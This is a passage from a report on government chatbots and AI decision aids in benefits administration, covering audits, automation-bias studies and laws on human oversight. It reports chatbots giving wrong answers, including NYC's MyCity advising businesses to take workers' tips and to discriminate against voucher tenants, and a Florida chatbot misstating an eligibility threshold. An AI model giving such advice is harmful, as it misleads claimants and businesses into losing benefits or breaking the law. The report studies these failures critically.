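The auditors asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly. With only six questions, each answer changes the score by 17 percentage points, so the result is only a warning sign. It is also out of date. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the audited version of Charlie as a rule-based system. The agency moved it to generative AI in November 2025, according to Particle.news' *Auditor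 General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, but its accuracy with real users remained unverified.

Ho and colleagues ran a broader test of chatbots for American unemployment insurance, most recently in July 2025. They found 25 states with a chatbot and asked each chatbot the same three questions. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question directly or linked to a page that did. Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, and eight on which documents to provide. Only six gave a directly relevant answer on whether someone who had left a job because of health problems could qualify.

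Most failures were obvious to the user, such as a request to rephrase the question, but others could have discouraged people from claiming benefits. New Jersey's chatbot answered a question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which a reader could have taken to mean unemployment insurance no longer existed. Colorado's answer to a question about health included a warning that quitting without good cause just to obtain benefits was fraud and could lead to criminal penalties.

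Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI and did much better on the three basic questions, so Ho and colleagues gave them eleven harder ones. Mississippi's and Indiana's each answered ten correctly, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. None accepted a false claim that people who quit because they dislike their job remain eligible.

The chatbots' mistakes mostly involved numbers and dates and were hard to spot. Mississippi's chatbot gave $780 as the minimum a claimant must have earned during the base period, the 12 months of past earnings that count towards a claim. That minimum actually applies to the highest-earning quarter of the period. Florida's chatbot gave the right formula, under which a particular claimant needed $4,500, but then listed $7,000 as too little. A reader who trusted that answer might have given up a valid claim.

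Personal answers such as Florida's also look much more like rulings than a list of frequently asked questions does. The US Department of Labor reserves advice on a claimant's own eligibility for civil servants, and Ho and colleagues think Indiana's chatbot gave such advice. They do not assume human staff would do better. The tax authorities' phone line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time in 1987, and this fell to 9% by 2008 after years of test calls. Unemployment call centres have no comparable record, so nobody knows whether the chatbots are better or worse than the staff.

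New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The following spring, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave landlords and employers illegal advice. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, it told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. The reporters chose their own questions, so their results cannot show how often ordinary users received wrong answers.

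The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, as saying of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." Kim was talking about losing the public's trust, but his remark may also be close to the truth about liability. A business that followed the chatbot's advice could still have faced a fine.

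In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable" (City & State, *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the city had not yet set a date for removing it. VICE reports that Mamdani has since discontinued it. The chatbot stayed online for more than a year and a half after the first reports of illegal advice.

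### Warnings, labels and responsibility

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the assistant may be wrong. In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested such a warning with about 5,000 people and published the results in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023). Participants used mock government web pages to answer three questions about a rent increase and three about health. One group had no chatbot. The others had a basic pop-up chatbot, a pop-up with a cartoon character, a full-page chatbot, or the full-page chatbot with a notice about the risks of AI.

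In the group without a chatbot, 46% agreed that AI was trustworthy, compared with 59% of people who saw the full-page chatbot, with or without the warning. Of those who saw the warning, 89% found the information itself trustworthy, as did 90% of those who didn't. The warning evidently did little to reduce the trust the chatbot had created.

The trial's other main result is less clear. People with access to a chatbot answered fewer questions correctly overall than people without one, but those who used it did better than those who ignored it. Only about 40% sent it a message, and they may already have been more careful than the rest. The trial also measured people's general opinions of AI, not whether a warning led them to check a wrong answer before acting on it.

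In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though some still followed wrong answers. Expressing doubt about a particular answer may therefore help more than a general notice on the page, but only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful, and the Florida chatbot gave no sign of doubt when it made its arithmetic error.

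Another common remedy is to make clear that the assistant is a machine. In *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots* (2023), Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen examined whether people were confused about this. They studied Kommune-Kari, a chatbot used by about 100 Norwegian municipalities. It had a woman's name and a cartoon face. They interviewed 16 residents and 18 municipal staff and analysed 2,663 conversations from six municipalities.

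All 16 residents said it was clear that they were using a chatbot, though the researchers had asked them to try it at least twice beforehand. The conversations were consistent with this. Half of the opening messages were 19 characters or shorter, about the length of a search query, and only 5% of the conversations had the greetings and personal pronouns that people use with one another. However, some staff recalled users who seemed to think they were writing to a person, mostly in the chatbot's early days.

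Kommune-Kari selected prepared answers, and Følstad and colleagues called for new research on chatbots that use language models, which can converse much more naturally. Labels telling users that a chatbot is automated have since become common, at least in the United States, and nearly all the unemployment chatbots in the 2025 audit had them. Michigan required users to accept a disclaimer before using its chatbot, and South Dakota's chatbot opened with a warning that its information might be out of date. The audit did not test whether users took any notice of these messages.

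Even a clear label would solve only part of the problem. Ana can know that she is using a machine and still believe that its answers are official, just as she trusts a printed government form. People may also misunderstand what the machine does. Many users of New York's assistant for WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children, thought the assistant was the application itself.

Blank and Osofsky would instead shift some of the responsibility to the agency. They propose letting people hold an agency to its general statements if they reasonably relied on them. When an answer depends on what the user typed, the agency would not have to honour it, but the user could cite it as a defence against penalties. They also propose that people be able to download the conversation, and that agencies date their answers and publish a record of changes. None of the federal agencies in the study published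 such a record.

Binding an agency to its general statements would be difficult where benefits are at stake, because under *Richmond* only Congress can authorise the payments. Protecting people from penalties is more practical. Congress has already done this narrowly in tax law, where a penalty caused by the tax authorities' mistaken written advice is cancelled if the taxpayer asked in writing and supplied accurate information. Under a similar rule for SNAP, Ana would still owe $300, but the agency could not also penalise her for following its answer.

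## When officials rely on an assistant's advice

Officials act on assistants' answers too. Suppose the official who handles Ana's renewal has a tool that reads the file and suggests a benefit amount, and the tool has missed the gift. The official can change the figure, so the agency can say that a person made the decision. But if she has forty files to finish and the figure looks normal, she may approve it without opening the bank records. In that case, the tool's suggestion determines in practice how the agency counts Ana's income, even though the official formally has decision authority.

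An assistant has de facto authority if the official using it would not catch a wrong figure. The official's record of agreeing with it is little evidence either way, because careful and inattentive officials both approve correct figures. The most useful studies therefore give people wrong advice, or compare people who have advice with people who don't.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an official to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss something the tool did not mention. In Ana's case the second mistake is more likely, because if the tool shows no gift, the official has no reason to ask about one.

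Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, much of it on pilots and control-room operators. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People also monitored machines less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention, which is normal for an official with a queue. Checking a fairly reliable tool usually turns up nothing, so it is easy to skip when files pile up.

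Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's prejudice. An official who suspects that a certain group hides income may treat a fraud flag on a member of that group as confirmation and stop looking. The same flag on someone she thinks of as honest seems odd to her, so she checks the file. Time pressure makes this worse because she can't examine every flag, and her prejudice determines which ones she examines. Officials then treat applicants unequally even if the tool is equally accurate for every group.

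Underreliance is the failure to use advice that would have improved one's answer. Some people stop trusting a tool after they see it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Others can't tell whether a suggestion is right and keep to what they know. Lack of time can also cause underreliance, since applying a familiar rule is quicker than checking an unfamiliar one. A hurried official may follow the tool's advice or ignore it, depending on which takes less effort.

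Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the first two biases in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about school teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but people followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, with no significant difference between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

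The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because it relied on a risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

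These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to human experts. They are less reassuring about deference in general, because someone who accepts bad advice as readily from an expert as from an algorithm is still accepting mistakes. The participants were also answering a survey about a hypothetical case, without other files waiting to be processed.

### Wrong and right suggestions in Los Angeles

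The most direct evidence on benefits advice comes from an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested them on the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, advise applicants but do not decide who is eligible. Many such caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, so few can be expert in any one.

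Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients and was told not to look anything up. The questions came from a set of 770 that the researchers based on errors found in audits of real SNAP cases, and at least two audit specialists confirmed each answer. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers controlled how many were wrong, so one caseworker's chatbot might be right 53% of the time and another's always right. For each wrong suggestion, they used the most plausible wrong answer the models had produced.

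Without suggestions, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher, and those whose chatbot was 53–73% accurate scored 8 points higher. Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because the questions were difficult and caseworkers without suggestions were only about as accurate as the worst chatbot.

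The harm is clearer on individual questions. At least some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion on 35 of them. The table gives the share of correct answers to these questions.

| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy (4 questions) | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 13% | 22% | 68% |

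Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy on easy questions as about two-thirds, though the averages in their chart imply 60%. The exact size is uncertain because there were only four easy questions. They also sorted questions by difficulty according to how well the group without suggestions had done, which probably exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard ones. Still, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty, and many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

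The same chatbot can help caseworkers on hard questions and harm them on easy ones. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right about 81% of the time on those questions to leave caseworkers no worse off. On hard questions, the break-even point was only about 17%. A real chatbot that the technology company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% when the researchers rewrote them in an open-ended form, closer to the way clients ask them. Its accuracy on easy questions alone may have been higher, but a chatbot in this range could plausibly make caseworkers less accurate on those questions.

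Caseworkers' accuracy rose steadily as the chatbot improved, until the chatbot was about 80% accurate. Beyond that their gains levelled off, and those with a 96–100% accurate chatbot averaged only 76%. On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was never wrong got 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. They consider it a much bigger problem than the wrong suggestions, since chatbots are likely to keep improving.

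But more trust would help only caseworkers who had a good chatbot. The caseworkers said they followed suggestions about 70% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. The caseworkers also could not tell which kind they had, as the correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). As a result, those with bad chatbots relied on them too much, and those with good chatbots relied on them too little. To help caseworkers tell good suggestions from bad ones, the researchers propose quoting the relevant policy word for word, but they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy.

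The experiment differed from office work in ways that could push the results in either direction. Caseworkers at their desks could open a policy manual, so they might catch more errors. They would also have to cope with interruptions and type their questions, whereas in the experiment the suggestions appeared automatically. Even so, the suggestions saved almost no time, with a median of 37 seconds a question compared with 38 without them. About 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too, and leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

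Government eligibility workers have more training and fewer programmes to learn, so they may be better at spotting mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

### Tools for people who decide

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied officials who have decision authority. They worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, whose adjudicators decide unemployment insurance claims. When a worker and a former employer give different reasons for a job ending, the adjudicator usually has to send them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and then drafts the questions. The adjudicator chooses the topics, edits the draft and later decides the claim without a recommendation from the tool.

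Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims. They used it in alternate weeks, with those who started with it chosen at random, and wrote 788 sets of questions. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared sets written for the same claim without knowing which had been written with the tool. Overall, the tool cut average drafting time by only four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers did not significantly prefer the drafts written with its help. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, though only half thought it saved them time.

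The adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. In the remaining cases they edited it, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the unedited drafts. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was little evidence of either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

That is encouraging, but it shows only that these adjudicators improved drafts, which is easier than noticing what a draft has left out. The researchers did not plant faulty drafts to see who would catch them. Conditions were also unusually good, because the adjudicators were relatively experienced, managers had helped to select them, and they had no backlog to clear. Even the questions they wrote without the tool during the trial were better than those the agency had originally sent for the same claims, with reviewers preferring the trial version 56%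 of the time and the original 26%. People evidently work more carefully in a trial than in an ordinary week, so the careful editing may not last. One adjudicator expected the tool to be most useful during a backlog, which is also when staff would have least time to edit.

The tool most clearly helped two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questions were weaker than their colleagues' unless they used the tool. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if further research confirms the result, a claimant's chances would depend less on which adjudicator handled the case.

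A tool may also be weakest in the cases where staff most want help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. Its caseworkers agree on a plan with each family and then write notes on every visit, call and email. The researchers asked a language model whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed progress on the plan, and one of the researchers read the same notes and answered the question herself.

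They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 in the shortest cases, 0.402 in cases that lasted roughly eight months to a year, and 0.470 in longer ones. Long cases more often involved courts, children living away from home and outside services. In the longest ones, problems also arose that were not foreseen in the plan. For example, a plan might call for a parent to communicate better with a child, but a court might then place the parent under house arrest, making visits impossible.

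Moon and colleagues tested how well the model read the notes but did not study how caseworkers used it. They chose a small model that could run on local computers because the notes were highly sensitive. A newer or larger model would probably do better. Still, their results suggest how automation bias could develop in practice. A caseworker who found the tool dependable in short cases would have reason to trust it, and might then also trust it in long cases, where it was less reliable.

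### Caddy and the supervisor's check

If the first person to see an assistant's suggestion can't judge it, an organisation can have a second person check it. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt and housing, did this with an assistant called Caddy. Its local group in Greater Manchester built the first version, and the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped develop it for wider use.

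*Building Caddy*, from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, describes how Citizens Advice advisers use Caddy, an AI assistant. An adviser who is helping a client types in a question. Caddy searches trusted sources, including GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer. A supervisor reviews the draft before it reaches the adviser, who then explains the answer to the client, so the client never deals with Caddy directly. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* notes that the supervisor can also edit the draft, add context or reject it.

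When an audience member asked whether the supervisor was unnecessary, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the role "a crucial safeguard" against the model's errors. Citizens Advice also relies on the accredited supervisor's approval to meet the requirement that organisations giving immigration advice in Britain be accredited.

Caddy's main test ran in six local offices. A government summary, *Caddy*, describes it as a randomised controlled trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, along with a control group. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without changes, usually within about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Neither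 account gives the number of advisers or explains how the trial assigned them to groups.

The last two results come from advisers describing their own work. Their confidence is a doubtful measure of quality, given how bad the Los Angeles caseworkers were at judging their chatbots. The 80% figure is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School's page treats it as the share that were correct. If a supervisor approves a plausible mistake, the figure goes up.

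Approval can be ambiguous. Reviewers checked how another i.AI tool had sorted more than 85,000 responses to a government consultation on health and disability benefits. According to *Insights*, the incubator's list of evaluations and blog posts, they left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses and took 19 seconds over each. The themes may have been good and easy to check, or 19 seconds may have been too short to find a reason to disagree. For Caddy, a specialist could settle the question by answering a sample of the same enquiries without seeing the drafts, then comparing those answers with the ones supervisors had approved.

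Citizens Advice already had too few experienced supervisors, and some advisers in the pilot found that waiting for a supervisor's approval slowed their work. They wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and by March 2025 the charity was considering allowing experienced advisers to do so. It also hoped to collect a set of fully reliable answers that could go out without review, which might eventually allow Caddy to answer simple questions from the public.

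Letting advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves would shorten the wait, but advisers usually consult Caddy because they don't know the answer, so they are often poorly equipped to check it. Experienced advisers could follow the links to the source if they had time. A bank of vetted answers is safer as long as someone updates it when the rules change and the software matches each question to the right answer. Older scripted chatbots often failed at this matching.

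By July 2026, Caddy had expanded well beyond its pilot to more than 40 local offices, with more than 70 others waiting, according to the incubator's page *Building better frontline services*. That page says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", while the government summary still says that advisers and supervisors always review them. The two pages may describe different versions, and neither explains what would make a check necessary. If supervisors now see only some drafts, the trial, in which they saw every draft, is little guide to the current service. The incubator has published evaluations of several of its other tools, but its list had only a blog post about Caddy.

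### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be able to override the software's output, or that their involvement be meaningful.

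Green begins with evidence that people are bad at supervising these tools. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and let their prejudices affect which advice they accept. If so, a policy that allows a doubtful tool on condition that someone supervises it doesn't provide the protection it is meant to. The policy also makes the tool look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the supervising official, and when something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the leaders who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

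The experience of Michigan's unemployment agency provides some support for this. In 2013 the agency introduced a fraud detection system that, according to Magesh and colleagues, led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, with fines of up to $100,000. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings and concluded that 93% of those the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of those involving staff. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much staff helped. But even with staff involved, getting 44% of fraud findings wrong is indefensible.

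Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child-abuse hotline where staff saw a computer-generated risk score when deciding which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Moon and colleagues cite other studies in which child-welfare workers overrode faulty recommendations or changed what they entered to get a more sensible result.

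The results from the hotline and Los Angeles probably differ because the staff had different information. Hotline staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with something they knew. The Los Angeles caseworkers had a short description of an invented client, their memory of the rules and a fluent suggestion, which gave them very little basis for contradicting the suggestion. Human oversight may therefore be much more effective when the person has information that the machine lacks.

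The caseworkers in Los Angeles did better with suggestions than without, even though some of the suggestions misled them. Defenders of oversight can also cite this result, since unaided staff make plenty of mistakes. It is a good reason to use accurate tools, but it gives little support to oversight itself. Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored higher if they had copied every answer, so their own judgment reduced the gain from the chatbot.

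Another objection to Green's remedy is that evidence and public review take time, and waiting for a useful tool hurts people who need help today. This objection has some force for a program that suggests questions or finds a page in a manual, but much less for one used to accuse people of fraud.

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues accept much of the criticism, but in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) they argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that suit the role. This makes Green's challenge easier to answer, because an agency can check at least some of these conditions before it relies on them. On the present evidence, Green is right that a rule requiring oversight proves very little, but the hotline study counts against the stronger conclusion that people can't oversee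 effectively.

### Conditions for real human judgment

The law has its own tests of meaningful human involvement. To be meaningfully involved in practice, an official needs enough time, independent information, the power to depart from the advice, and no penalty for doing so. An agency can check whether its officials have each of these.

An agency can easily measure the time its officials spend on each case. If they spend less than two minutes on an application, as Canadian visa officers reportedly do, there is good reason to doubt that they read the evidence, but a longer average doesn't prove that they do. The agency would learn more by placing test files with known mistakes in the ordinary queue and counting how many its staff correct. It could repeat the test during a backlog to see whether staff correct fewer mistakes under pressure, which neither the Los Angeles nor the Colorado study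 measured. The test files would have to be fictional so that an undetected mistake harmed nobody.

Independent information means the official can see the evidence itself as well as the tool's summary. For Ana's renewal, this would include her bank record, her explanation of the gift and the text of the rule. It also helps if officials form a view before seeing the tool's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. They report that these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but that people disliked the most effective ones. An agency that didn't want to impose this on every case could ask officials to decide a random sample of files unaided. Comparing those decisions with the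 ones officials make after seeing the tool's advice would show how much the advice changes their decisions and whether it makes them more accurate.

Officials also need to be able to change the result in the software, because a right to change it is of little use if the software doesn't let them. Even when they can change it, they may not. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The low rate alone doesn't show that the clerks were too passive, because a very accurate program would also give them little to correct. Testing clerks on files with known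 errors would show whether they were overlooking mistakes or had few to correct.

Officials are often penalized informally for disagreeing with an assistant. If approving a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, every disagreement puts the official further behind. Performance scores can have the same effect if they give speed and punctuality far more weight than accuracy, as at Canada's tax agency. Officials can also blame the tool if they follow a wrong suggestion, but not if they override a correct one. An agency can time approvals and rejections, and check whether staff who disagree more often receive worse appraisals as a result. It can also audit equal samples of agreements and disagreements, so that disagreeing doesn't attract more scrutiny.

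Meeting these conditions takes staff time, which is usually what the tool was supposed to save. Colorado's adjudicators had time to think, could read the claim themselves and could rewrite every question, and the tool saved them four seconds on average. An agency that expects to cut staff after introducing a similar tool needs to explain who will do the checking.

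## Legal rights to a human decision, a human review and a human contact

Agencies that want to save staff time have little reason to protect human judgment unless the law requires it. The "right to a human" that campaigners often call for covers three separate rights. A right to a human decision means that a person decides the case. A right to human review means that a person reconsiders a machine's decision. A right to human contact means that someone can speak to a person, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

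Ana could have a human decision, a human review or human contact without the other two. If an official reads her file and cuts her benefit because of the gift, but her state offers no hearing and no working phone line, she gets a human decision without review or contact. If a program cuts the benefit and an official reconsiders after she sends in a form, she gets a review, perhaps without ever speaking to anyone. If a call-centre worker answers within a minute but can only read out the program's result, she gets only contact.

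SNAP applicants largely have the right to a human decision and a human review. States generally have to use civil servants hired on merit to certify households, and applicants can ask for a hearing. Federal rules set no maximum wait on the phone, but in *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024) a federal court ruled against Missouri over phone lines so overloaded that applicants could not complete their interviews.

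### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018, though criminal investigations have separate rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop someone's benefit clearly has such effects.

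The exceptions are wide, however. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Benefits agencies are more likely to rely on national law, so a claimant may have a right to safeguards but not to a human decision. Germany's social code, for example, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss, such as Ana's explanation of her gift.

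The word "solely" is also hard to apply. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no machine decides entirely by itself, because people choose the model, select the training data and keep the system running. If any human contribution were enough to make a decision not "solely" automated, Article 22 would never apply. Huq concludes that the right makes sense only if it concerns what a person does after the program has processed a particular case. Even then, the GDPR does not define a meaningful review, which could mean reconsidering the merits or just checking that the procedure ran correctly.

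The difficult case in practice is an organisation where a person formally decides but nearly always follows the machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

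The CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring was an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. People who face an automated decision can demand meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could have demanded this information only from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it.

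This nearly makes de facto authority a legal test. By the same reasoning, a tool that only suggests benefit amounts might fall under Article 22 if officials almost always follow it. That would extend the judgment, which concerned a score that one organisation passed to another for a decision about a contract. The court also gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether the test would be met when staff rarely change the tool's result, as with the Polish job-centre clerks.

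The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Huq had described the article as an opt-out. The court's reading protects people who don't know that a program decided their case.

### Britain, Canada and the AI Act

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with the looser Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.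 Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. For many other decisions, a right to human review has in effect replaced a qualified right to a human decision.

Under the new Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and on 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by the London public-technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human review afterwards. Meaningful involvement beforehand takes the decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, while reconsidering it afterwards helps the organisation comply with them.

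This gives agencies an incentive to have an official approve each decision, because doing so might free them from the duty to offer the special safeguards afterwards. Other data protection and public law duties would remain. LOTI and Shoosmiths insist that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. If regulators don't check this, officials could rush their approvals and leave claimants with a weaker right to challenge the decisions later.

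Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy that binds federal departments but not private companies, avoids part of this problem by covering systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. The immigration department says its visa tools make no decisions, but that alone does not put them outside the directive.

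The safeguards depend on a system's impact level, which the department determines with a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, higher levels require more human involvement, and every system needs a way for people to challenge its decisions. In the April 2024 version of the directive, a person had to make the final decision at the top two of four levels. The government has reviewed the directive since then. The department still rates its own system, and applicants may see the harm very differently, as they did with visa delays.

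The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. People seriously harmed by a decision can ask the agency to explain what part the system played. But the Act does not require a person to decide every case, and giving officials the power to override the system does not entitle Ana to have them use that power.

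These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Benefit-eligibility systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A chatbot that only explains benefit rules is not in the high-risk class, but one that tells claimants whether they personally qualify, as Indiana's unemployment chatbot seemed to do, would be much harder to classify.

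### The right to reach a person

The clearest rights to human contact protect customers. The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online loans. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, if a company uses a chatbot or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a person to help them understand how the contract would affect their finances. The right applies before the consumer signs. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* adds that it also applies afterwards in justified cases. The right binds traders, so it does not cover someone asking a public agency about a benefit.

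Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, is much more detailed. It bans companies from offering only automated service. Customers who call or write online must be able to ask for a person at any point, starting from the main menu. That person must respond in real time and, if the customer is dissatisfied, transfer the call to a supervisor. If no supervisor is free within three minutes, the company may call back the same working day. The company must not end a call because the wait is too long. A call doesn't count as answered if the customer cannot explain the problem and ask for a person, so a loop like the one that trapped Ana would breach the law.

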